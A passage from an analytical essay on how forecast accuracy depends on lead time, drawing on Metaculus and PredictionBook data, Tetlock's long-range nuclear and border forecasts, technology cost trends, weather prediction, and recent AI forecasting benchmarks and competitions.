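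A low average score can also hide a consistent error. On both sites, events happened less often than people predicted, and the gap grew with lead time. Most questions were about whether something would happen, and people may be reluctant to give a very low probability to a plausible event that still has years to occur. A straight-line correction fitted to half of the PredictionBook data lowers a 60% forecast to 55% when the lead time is under a year, and to 41% when it is over five years. The long-range corrections worked poorly on the other half of the data, so they indicate the direction of the error better than its size. Part of the error in long-range forecasts is therefore a bias towards "yes", which people can correct for without waiting for more evidence.

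### Why the same records give different answers

niplav analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook in each of the ways described earlier: pooling every forecast, comparing questions with each other, and comparing forecasts of the same question. A positive number in the table means that error was larger at longer lead times.

| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
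|---|---|---|
| All forecasts pooled (correlation) | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Between questions (correlation) | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Within questions (rise in Brier score per day of lead time) | 0.0030 | 0.0025 |

The pooled correlations are close to zero and have opposite signs. When questions are compared with each other, the Metaculus result is indistinguishable from chance, while PredictionBook questions that ran longer received slightly better forecasts. Only when forecasts on the same question are compared do both sites show the expected increase in accuracy as the event approaches.

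The size of the within-question result is much less reliable than its direction. At 0.0030 a day, error would grow by 0.09 with each extra month of lead time and pass 1, the worst possible score, at about a year. This happens because the result averages the slopes of straight lines fitted to questions of very different lengths. Error can fall by at most 1, so the slope can be as steep as about 0.1 a day on a question with forecasts spread over ten days, but can hardly exceed 0.001 on one with forecasts spread over 1,000 days. The short questions dominate the average, and extending their slopes to longer lead times gives impossibly large errors. PredictionBook's slope was initially an impossible 1.37 a day, and became plausible only after niplav dropped questions with fewer than ten forecasts.

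Subtracting each question's average error from the error of every forecast on it is a less fragile way to adjust for difficulty. After that adjustment, error rises with lead time on both sites, but the correlation is very small, so lead time explains little of why one forecast on a question is better than another. Who made the forecast and what had happened by then matter more, and a careless person's late forecast can easily be worse than a careful person's early one.

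niplav also tried to estimate the lead time at which forecasts become no better than always answering 50%. The pooled data gave anything from less than a day to 18 years, depending on the site and on the shape of the fitted curve. Fits to single questions produced averages longer than the age of the universe, because on some questions error hardly changed with time. There may be no general limit of this kind to find. A question about population growth and a question about a coalition government become unpredictable at different distances, and averaging the two doesn't give a useful number for either.

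### Prediction markets

The time left before an event can affect its market price even when the evidence doesn't change. Suppose a contract pays $1 in three years if an event happens, and a trader is 97% sure that it will. If she could earn 5% a year elsewhere, she should pay no more than 0.97/1.05³, or about 84 cents. The price can therefore stay at 84 cents even if everybody agrees on 97%. Similarly, if traders think an event has a 3% chance, none of them gains by betting against it until its price rises above about 16 cents, so the price can be five times as high as the probability they believe.

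With a month left, the same trader would pay almost 97 cents. When the date is far off, prices of likely events are too low and prices of unlikely events are too high, and this distortion shrinks as the date approaches. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found this pattern in real prices, which were reasonably well calibrated close to expiry and biased further away.

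In the three-year example, the distortion adds about 0.017 to the expected Brier score, nearly as much as the Metaculus community's score improved between a year and six months before settlement. An analyst who plotted market error against time would count its disappearance as better forecasting, although no trader had learned anything. Someone who knows the interest rate can correct much of the distortion on the first day. The problem is worst where long-dated markets mostly concern unlikely events. On PredictIt, a political betting site, most markets that ran for over a year were about whether a named person would run for president, and many of those people were unlikely to run.

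Well-chosen forecasters can be more accurate than prediction markets. In the passages that Kokotajlo quotes from *Superforecasting*, the Good Judgment Project's prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat those markets by 15% to 30%. But these markets didn't use real money, and Tetlock concedes that the tournament never showed that superforecasters could reliably beat large, heavily traded markets.

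### The gain per halving of lead time

A month of waiting matters more when the event is two months away than when it is five years away. Dividing the fall in error by the number of times the lead time halved makes the gains comparable. Going from a year to six months is one halving, and going from six months to one month is about 2.6 halvings. A negative gain means error was higher at the shorter lead time.

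| Forecasts | Lead time | Fall in Brier score | Halvings | Gain per halving (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community | 6 months to 1 month | 0.015 | 2.6 | 0.006 |
| Metaculus community | 1 year to 6 months | 0.018 | 1 | 0.018 |
| Metaculus community | 3 years to 1 year | −0.012 | 1.6 | −0.008 |
| Metaculus weighted forecast | 1 year to 1 month | 0.005 | 3.6 | 0.001 |
| PredictionBook | 4 years to 2 years (midpoints of ranges) | −0.013 | 1 | −0.013 |

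The set of questions differs between the two ends of every row, so none of these figures measures how much forecasts improved on the same questions. The negative figures almost certainly arise because the long-range questions were easier. The positive ones are probably too low for the same reason, but they can't be far too low. The community's error a year ahead was 0.145, so even if it had fallen to zero on those questions by the last month, the gain would have averaged only 0.04 per halving of the time left.

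The Good Judgment Project's results can't be used to calculate a gain in Brier score, but they can be used to measure forecasting skill on the same scale, in halvings of lead time. If superforecasters at 300 days did at least as well as ordinary forecasters at 100, choosing them improved accuracy at least as much as halving the lead time 1.6 times. Tetlock's comparison of 400 days with 80 gives a figure of 2.3.

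Waiting from 2026 until 2028 halves the lead time for a question that settles in 2030, from four years to two. For the funder whose question settles in 2036, the same wait reduces lead time from ten years to eight, about a third of a halving. That would lower her expected Brier score by 0.006 at the Metaculus community's best rate in the table, and by 0.013 at the upper limit of 0.04 per halving. Both figures assume that a rate from the final year before settlement also holds a decade ahead, which is about the range of the longest forecast in niplav's PredictionBook data.

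## Forecasts five to twenty-five years ahead

Few people have recorded probabilities for events 25 years away. Tetlock collected some as a sideline to a larger project on expert judgement. He asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely it was that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers in 2022, when the last 25-year deadline passed.

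### Nuclear weapons and borders

A country counted as a new nuclear power only if it had officially declared its weapons and carried out at least one verifiable test. Each group judged 21 candidates, including Iran, Japan, Brazil and Sweden. India and Pakistan held their tests in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The 40 border questions covered secessions and disputes between neighbours, and nine had ended in a change by 2022.

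The forecasters worked quickly, at about one country per minute, and chose probabilities from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. The researchers classed 15 of the 47 as experts on nuclear proliferation and 9 of the 34 as experts on borders, based on the careers and publications the forecasters reported. The table gives Brier scores with two baselines. One comes from always answering with the share of events that actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance, and the other from always answering 0%.

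| Question | Years ahead | Share that happened | Base rate | Always 0% | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
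| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts and non-experts both beat the two baselines at 10 and 25 years. Error grew by 0.002 per year of lead time on nuclear weapons and by 0.005 on borders. Expertise lowered error on nuclear weapons by 0.02, as much as shortening the lead time by ten years would. Similarly, the table shows that experts looking 25 years ahead did slightly better than non-experts looking 10 years ahead. The ten-year figure is very rough, however, because the estimates behind it (0.02 and 0.002) have standard errors of about half their size. Moving each by one standard error gives anything from three to thirty years.

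Experts did better mainly because they were better at distinguishing the countries that would test a weapon from those that would not. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test one and 9% to the others, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea first tested a weapon nine years later.

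Experts on borders had no advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because nuclear engineering rests on better-defined principles than the politics of secession. That is plausible, but two topics are too few to test it.

Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy on both topics, and helped most at 25 years. A more complex method, which assumes forecasters hold different information and tries to combine it, did better than the simple average at 5 and 10 years, although it had the advantage of starting from the true base rates. At 25 years the simple average was slightly better. The researchers' explanation is that specialised knowledge still helps somewhat at 10 years, whereas most disagreement about 25 years is noise.

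Some of the long-range error came from a mistake in reasoning. If a country has a 20% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 67%. Most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than a constant risk implies, though proliferation experts came closest. Forecasters can correct this mistake by calculation when making the forecast, without waiting for new evidence.

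### What the slopes measure

Each person gave all three probabilities in one sitting, so nobody learned anything new between the 25-year forecast and the 5-year one. The slopes of 0.002 and 0.005 measure how error grows with the forecast's time horizon. To measure the effect of waiting, Tetlock would have had to ask the same people about 2022 again in 2002 or 2012.

The slopes can be used to estimate the gain from waiting only if forecasters in later years are as good at judging the next five years as they were in 1997. On that assumption, a two-year wait would reduce error by about 0.004 on nuclear weapons and 0.01 on borders. These figures are close to the 0.006 to 0.013 estimated from the shorter-range data for a funder with a ten-year question, but both estimates extrapolate to a case the data don't cover.

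Much of the growth in error is also unrelated to forecasting skill, because base rates rise as deadlines get longer. A straight line fitted to the base-rate baseline in the table shows its error rising by about 0.003 a year on nuclear weapons and 0.004 a year on borders. The baseline doesn't distinguish between countries, and on nuclear weapons its error grew faster than the forecasters' error did.

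Skill relative to that baseline, however, fell between 5 and 25 years on borders and rose on nuclear weapons. On borders, forecasters removed about a third of the baseline's error at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth at 25, which looks like a real loss of foresight. On nuclear weapons, experts removed none of the error at 5 years, two thirds at 10 and half at 25. They gave higher probabilities to countries that tested than to countries that did not, and the gap widened from 55 percentage points at 5 years to 63 at 25.

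That widening is weak evidence, because the nuclear results depend on three countries. The only event at the 5-year horizon was Pakistan's tests, which came a year after the 1997 group made its forecasts. The regression behind the 0.002 slope has 252 data points, but they come from 42 combinations of country and starting year, each used three times for experts and three times for non-experts, so the standard errors are probably too small. Lead time and expertise together explained only 5% of the variation in error.

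The choice of topics also favoured the forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately picked topics that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years, and they describe the result as coming from "easy questions in a placid period of history." About 65% of all answers were 0%. Forecasters who thought the chance was 3% had to answer either 0% or 10%, so the data can't show whether they could tell a remote possibility from a negligible one.

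A single event could have reversed the ranking of experts and non-experts. In 1997, proliferation experts put the probability that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and non-experts put it at 13%. None was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been used in that decade, the experts' average score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. Recoding Iran as a nuclear power, by contrast, would have slightly increased the experts' advantage.

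### The same countries, nine years apart

Tetlock asked about nuclear weapons in both 1988 and 1997, but the earlier and later forecasts can't be compared directly because none of the 1988 forecasts had the same deadline as a 1997 forecast. Nineteen of the candidates were on both lists, but the 1988 deadlines fell in 1993, 1998 and 2013, and the 1997 deadlines in 2002, 2007 and 2022.

Two pairs of forecasts have different deadlines but the same correct answers. The first pair is the 25-year forecasts from 1988 and the 10-year forecasts from 1997, because none of the nineteen countries changed its nuclear status between 2007 and 2013. The second is the 10-year forecasts from 1988 and the 5-year forecasts from 1997, because Pakistan had tested a nuclear weapon by both deadlines and North Korea by neither. Comparing the scores within each pair would give a rough measure of how much forecasts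 improved between 1988 and 1997, a period that included the end of the Cold War.

The published results don't allow this comparison, because they pool the two years and give no scores by country. Even with the original answers, the later deadline in each pair would allow a different amount of time for the event to happen. Most of the forecasters would be different people, and at most two of the nineteen outcomes would be "yes". So the longest-running set of expert probabilities yet scored doesn't cleanly measure how much is gained by waiting.

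### Whether experts fall to chance after five years

Popular accounts are much more pessimistic about long-range forecasts. The Washington Times (2012) reported that experts' long-term predictions were about as accurate as monkeys throwing darts. In a magazine article quoted in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible*, Tetlock and a co-author wrote that most experts were only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps at predicting events five years away. Tetlock wrote in *Superforecasting* that accuracy in his earlier research "declined toward chance five years out."

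That research appeared in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which does not show accuracy falling to chance at five years. Muehlhauser checked the claim in his review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The book's "short-term" forecasts looked one or two years ahead, and its "long-term" ones mostly three to five. Only a few 10-year forecasts had come due by then, and no 25-year ones. Accuracy was closer to chance for the long-term forecasts, but the decline was smaller than Muehlhauser had assumed when he first heard the claim. A commenter in the discussion thread "How feasible is long-range forecasting?" (Open Phil) read his table of the results as showing similar calibration for short and long lead times, which would mean the loss was mostly in discrimination.

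Tetlock and colleagues now reject the stronger versions. They write that the book did not show that experts do no better than chance, and that it had no data bearing directly on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile. It did show that experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields, and struggled to beat base rates when forecasting changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators. When events are rare, base rates are much harder to beat than chance, so an expert can easily beat chance and still do worse than base rates.

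This also limits a projection in the newer study. Tetlock and colleagues extended their error curves to project that border forecasts would become as bad as always answering 50% after slightly more than 50 years, while nuclear experts would still beat that rule at 100 years. But always answering 0% scored 0.12 on the 25-year nuclear questions, so forecasters can beat the 50% rule on rare events without knowing anything about a particular country.

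### Why old forecasts teach little

Muehlhauser hoped to use old forecasts to learn how far ahead forecasting is useful, but concluded that most of them can't be used for this. Many are too vague to grade. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others are precise but hard to check, such as a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, because the available sources had no figures for exactly that year.

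Old forecasts also rarely come with probabilities, so a researcher can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was well calibrated, having given each prediction 50%, or badly overconfident, having given each one 90%. Baselines are usually missing too, so an impressive record may only mean that the questions were easy. Forecasters often had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check their answers. Few studies let a researcher work out why one method beat another.

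Muehlhauser's last objection is about whether Tetlock's results apply to a funder. Tetlock's project used carefully written questions with clear answers and available base rates. Muehlhauser's colleagues wrote their own questions quickly while filling in grant documents, often about things that had never happened. He thought this difference alone might make their forecasts less accurate than those in the 2005 book. But his colleagues had training in calibration that Tetlock's experts probably lacked, and some of their grants depended on stable trends continuing.

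### Technology forecasts

Studies of old technology forecasts report success rates from 14% to 80%, and much of the variation comes from how each study defined success. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluates 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020 from five sources published or written up around the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with four to ten of them grading each one. A technology counted as available if a tested system existed anywhere in the world, someone offered it for sale, or an army used it, even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76.

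Kott and Perconti contrast this with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which found success rates of 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. That study counted a forecast as successful only if the technology arrived within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1996 about 2020, that means between about 2013 and 2027. If the technology had arrived in 2005, Fye and colleagues would have counted a failure, whereas Kott and Perconti would have given full credit. The two figures don't conflict, because Kott and Perconti measured whether a technology existed by a given date, while Fye and colleagues measured whether the forecaster got the timing right.

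The fall from 38% to 14% suggests that timing is harder to predict further ahead, especially since the rule gave longer forecasts a wider window. But the two figures come from different forecasts, and the longer ones may have been about more ambitious technologies. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the study's random-guessing baseline. He also commissioned a follow-up with the same approach and decided that nobody should draw major conclusions from it, partly because it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen.

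Kott and Perconti's high average is hard to interpret. They removed the forecasters' caveats, so "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available", which could have lowered the grades. But they also did not count technologies that nobody predicted, which favored the forecasters, since a writer who listed many plausible weapons would not be marked down for missing the most important one. Without a baseline, it is unclear how much knowledge a grade of 0.76 required.

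Predictions about sensing, communications, command and electronic warfare were more accurate, averaging 0.87, than those about weapons, armour and vehicles, which averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite a similar result from Albright (2002), who examined forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, against fewer than half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing was already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters could get much right by assuming that the trend would continue.

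### How error in cost trends grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested that kind of extrapolation on yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and industrial chemicals. For each year in the record, they forecast later costs using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Because each technology's cost in a given year was forecast from several earlier years, this test comes closer to measuring the effect of waiting than Tetlock's three deadlines do.

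Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year the cost changes by a constant percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years into the future. Her expected squared error is then

K²(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term comes from shocks that have yet to happen, which no amount of past data can reveal. The second comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, a mistake that compounds every year. K itself also has to be estimated, so when Farmer and Lafond measure errors in units of the estimated K, they multiply the bracket by (m − 1)/(m − 3).

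Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five past changes. Error grew with lead time roughly as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The reason appears to be that good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less than in the simple model. Allowing for this brought the predicted errors into line with the actual ones, although they chose the strength of the effect to fit the data. At the longest lead times, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

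The test excluded 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known which technologies to leave out, so real errors were probably larger than the test suggests. Expert judgement doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three.

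The formula can show the benefit of waiting two years. Suppose a funder wants to know what a technology will cost in 2036. Waiting from 2026 to 2028 shortens the lead time from ten years to eight and adds two years of data. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) as a multiple of K.

| Yearly changes on record in 2026 | Error if she forecasts in 2026 | Error if she forecasts in 2028 | Reduction |
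|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 24% |
| 20 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 15% |
| 33 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 13% |

Waiting helps most with a new technology, because two more years of data considerably improve the estimate of its trend. When the record is long, the trend is already fairly clear, and waiting helps almost entirely because it leaves less time for shocks before the date being forecast. Even a forecaster who knew the trend perfectly would reduce her typical error by 11% by waiting two years.

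Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly price changes for solar panels, with an average fall of about 10% a year and a K of 0.15. With their allowance for runs of good and bad years, a ten-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.1, and waiting two years would reduce that to about 1.9. They put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at only about 5%. The expected Brier score of that forecast is 0.0475, so even waiting until 2030 could not improve it by more than that on average. By waiting, a buyer could therefore learn a lot about the price in 2030 but very little about whether panels would get cheaper.

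## Whether forecasters themselves get better over the years

The estimates so far of what a funder gains by waiting until 2028 assume that forecasters will not improve by then. If they do improve, the funder gains more by waiting, and a forecast made in 2030 about 2035 should on average be more accurate than one made in 2025 about 2030.

### Weather

Weather forecasting is the clearest case of improvement at a fixed lead time. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) report that the skill of forecasts 3 to 10 days ahead has been rising by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was about as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. According to The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather*, one-week forecasts are now about as good as typical three-day forecasts were in 1980.

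*The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (Bauer and colleagues, 2015) credits scientific research, supercomputers, satellites and other observations for better weather forecasts. Satellites give forecasters more information about the current state of the atmosphere, while better physics and faster computers let them work out more of what follows from it. These advances were expensive, and the paper compares the experiments and facilities involved to those of particle physics.

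Because weather forecasts improve by only a day per decade, somebody planning an outdoor wedding next Saturday gains about as much accuracy by waiting until tomorrow as meteorology gained in ten years. This progress also has a limit, because chaos in the atmosphere makes the weather effectively random about 15 days ahead (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, September 2026).

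### Feedback

Meteorologists compare their forecasts with the actual weather every day. If a new method makes five-day forecasts worse, they can find out within weeks and drop it. A single weather station supplies about 3,650 results per decade at each lead time.

Economists get much less feedback than weather forecasters. A forecast of a country's growth next year can be checked only once a year, so a decade gives ten results per country, and statistical agencies often revise them afterwards. Adding more countries helps less than it seems to, because a financial crisis or a pandemic hits most of them at once. Governments and central banks also change policy in response to economic forecasts, whereas weather forecasts don't affect the weather. Even a sizable improvement in economists' year-ahead forecasts would take a long time to show up in the record.

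A 2025 forecast about 2030 and a 2030 forecast about 2035 concern different events, so luck and differences in difficulty don't cancel out, and measuring improvement takes many results. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), a leading language model's Brier scores had a standard deviation of about 0.18 across questions. With that much variation, detecting an improvement of 0.01 at the usual level of statistical confidence takes roughly 2,500 independent questions from each period, even if both sets are equally hard. A weather service collects that many quickly, but Tetlock's study of 25-year forecasts had only 21 countries and 40 borders.

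Small samples also make it hard to tell which forecasters to learn from. Lu cites a simulation in which a perfect forecaster competed against one whose probabilities contained a lot of random error. With 50 questions, the noisy forecaster won 24% of the time.

Delay is a further problem for ten-year questions. A forecaster who makes a batch of ten-year forecasts every year, starting in 2026, gets her first results in 2036, after making nine more batches without knowing whether her method works. Her later results are not independent, since each batch shares nine of its ten years with the one before, so a 40-year career covers only about four separate decades. Practice can improve short-range forecasting, but hardly anyone gets enough practice at ten-year forecasting to improve at it.

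### AI forecasters

AI systems have improved at forecasting much faster than weather forecasts have, though on questions about events weeks or months away. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the main record of this progress, ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about the future. Half of the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and software generates the other half from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics. At launch, expert forecasters beat the best language model.

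The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, has projected several times when AI would match superforecasters. Its *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which pointed to parity in late 2026. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds updated the projection in January 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The gap was then 0.017, and they expected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

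Parity with superforecasters seems to have come a few months early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which combines several language models and searches for recent news, was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

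Those results compare answers that superforecasters gave once, in July 2024, with the leading AI systems' answers to different questions in 2026. The comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the institute acknowledges becomes less reliable with time. The institute plans to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the objection is sound, since teamwork improved accuracy in the original tournaments.

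ForecastBench also gives participants the market price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, Dominus (2026) examines how much participants' forecasts add to that price. The benchmark now reports scores on an index where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. Dominus calculates that someone who just submitted the market price would score 70.9. In August 2026, Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

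The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the market price in their instructions and 51.5 without it. These models lacked the search tools of the leading entries, so 51.5 understates what AI can do. But a funder asking an obscure technical question about 2036 will probably have no market price to supply, so results that depend on one are a poor guide to how well the system would do for her.

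The same analysis shows that trends in scores can easily mislead. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old and hadn't changed. The index fell because the benchmark rescales everyone's score by the average difficulty of all its market questions, which had become harder on average.

Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. A team of its ten best bots trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, and neither was statistically significant. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AI would overtake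 its professionals by mid-2027.

The improvement was not steady, because the bots' relative score got worse until mid-2025. It is also uncertain. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a 95% interval from a deficit of 4.87 points to a lead of 2.37. Bots in general did not catch up with the professionals. A team of all 274 bots in the summer season trailed them by 12.08 points, so a funder who picks an AI forecaster at random shouldn't expect professional accuracy.

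On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer in Texas built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The questions covered subjects including oil prices, a hantavirus outbreak and restrictions on data centres. This was one competition, and the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, so the win is weaker evidence of parity than the matches against professionals.

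In the earlier study, Lu often judges AI more harshly than the data justify. The study covers 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, had an average Brier score of 0.135 on the main set of 334, which Lu contrasts with 0.0225 for experts hired by Metaculus. But 0.0225, the score for giving 85% to an event that happens, is the experts' median across questions, and a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst misses were. The experts' mean was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's, although they answered only 157 of the questions. On a smaller second set, the experts' mean was 0.122 and o3's was 0.138, a difference well within the margin of error. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the experts were ahead.

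### Leaked answers

Researchers often test AI on events that have already happened. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or it may find it in a search result edited after the event. Either makes the model look better at forecasting than it is.

Lu avoided the first by using only questions from after the models' training data ended. To check for the second, Lu collected news for 130 of the questions on the day each one opened, before anybody could know the answer. o3 scored 0.138 on these and 0.135 on the rest, for which Lu had gathered the news afterwards. If leaks had helped much, o3 should have scored clearly better on the rest.

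Other claims are less secure. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system with an average error of 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. Finding the answers to 3% of questions would lower the system's average error by about 0.003, which is its entire lead. Leaks could have affected that many questions, since a system usually reads several search results for each one. The review concludes that the parity claims it examined were not rigorous enough to rule out leaks or chance.

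ForecastBench's own rankings and the Metaculus competitions don't have this weakness, because participants answer before the outcome occurs. But researchers have to wait for results, so they mostly learn about forecasts with short lead times.

### From months to decades

| Test | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lu's Metaculus questions | 38 days on average | o3 and experts too close to separate |
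| Metaculus bots against professionals, spring 2026 | Under 5 months | Professionals ahead, not significantly |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Up to 4 months | AI first, second and fifth |
| Cassi's leading ForecastBench entry, to August 2026 | Up to 3 months | Level with superforecasters |

The spring figure follows from the dates in Metaculus' report, which covers 297 questions that settled between January and May. Cassi's entry dates from 10 May 2026, so none of its forecasts that had settled by 11 August could have covered more than three months. ForecastBench's first human forecasts date from July 2024, so its comparisons with people can't yet cover much more than two years.

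Even at these lead times, AI has mostly caught up with the best forecasts already available. On market questions, Dominus calculates that the superforecasters' average error in 2024 was 0.017 lower than the market's, and Cassi's in 2026 was 0.022 lower. The difference of 0.005 is far too small to distinguish from chance. Someone with access to superforecasters in 2024 would have gained little accuracy by waiting two years for AI.

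The change in cost is much larger. A superforecaster report can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, whereas FutureSearch, a startup, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Funders with hundreds of small grants to assess could never have bought human forecasts for all of them, so AI may be a real improvement for such funders.

Nobody has rigorously tested how much of this carries over to ten-year questions. AI systems read far more than a person can. This helps most when the relevant evidence already exists but is scattered, so it should help less with an event ten years away. Other strengths, such as averaging many forecasts and checking that 5-year and 25-year probabilities are consistent, should carry over better. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an edge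 over periods of years.

Funders also tend to ask conditional questions, such as how likely a method is to work if they pay to develop it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), a blog post based on conversations with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at these questions.

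Software could in principle get around the slow feedback that prevents people from learning to forecast decades ahead. The same post describes an ideal experiment in which researchers remove an AI's knowledge of recent events and ask it to forecast them. If a model knew nothing after 2016, researchers could score its ten-year forecasts today, change its methods and try again. Startups already rerun their systems on snapshots of past news. But a current language model may already know the outcomes of events before its training data end, so these tests are reliable only for later events, which usually cover months rather than years. A ten-year test needs a model trained entirely on older text, with no later material included by mistake.

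Such a model could answer thousands of questions, but all of them would be about the same decade, 2016 to 2026. If it had underestimated the chance of a pandemic, hundreds of its forecasts about travel, trade and employment would be wrong for the same reason. Researchers who then adjusted it until it did well might only have fitted it to the events of those ten years.

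## Forecasts of AI capabilities one to four years ahead

AI systems have caught up with good human forecasters on short-range questions, but people have often done badly at forecasting AI itself. Enough of their forecasts from 2021 onwards have resolved to show how large the errors were and whether later forecasts of the same things were more accurate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

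Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisers were mainly interested in the long run, but they included some questions with deadlines within three years, partly to check whether people who were right about those held different views about the distant future.

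Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts again. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, so haste probably doesn't explain their errors.

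By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH is a set of problems from school math contests, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY is a reading comprehension test.

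| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

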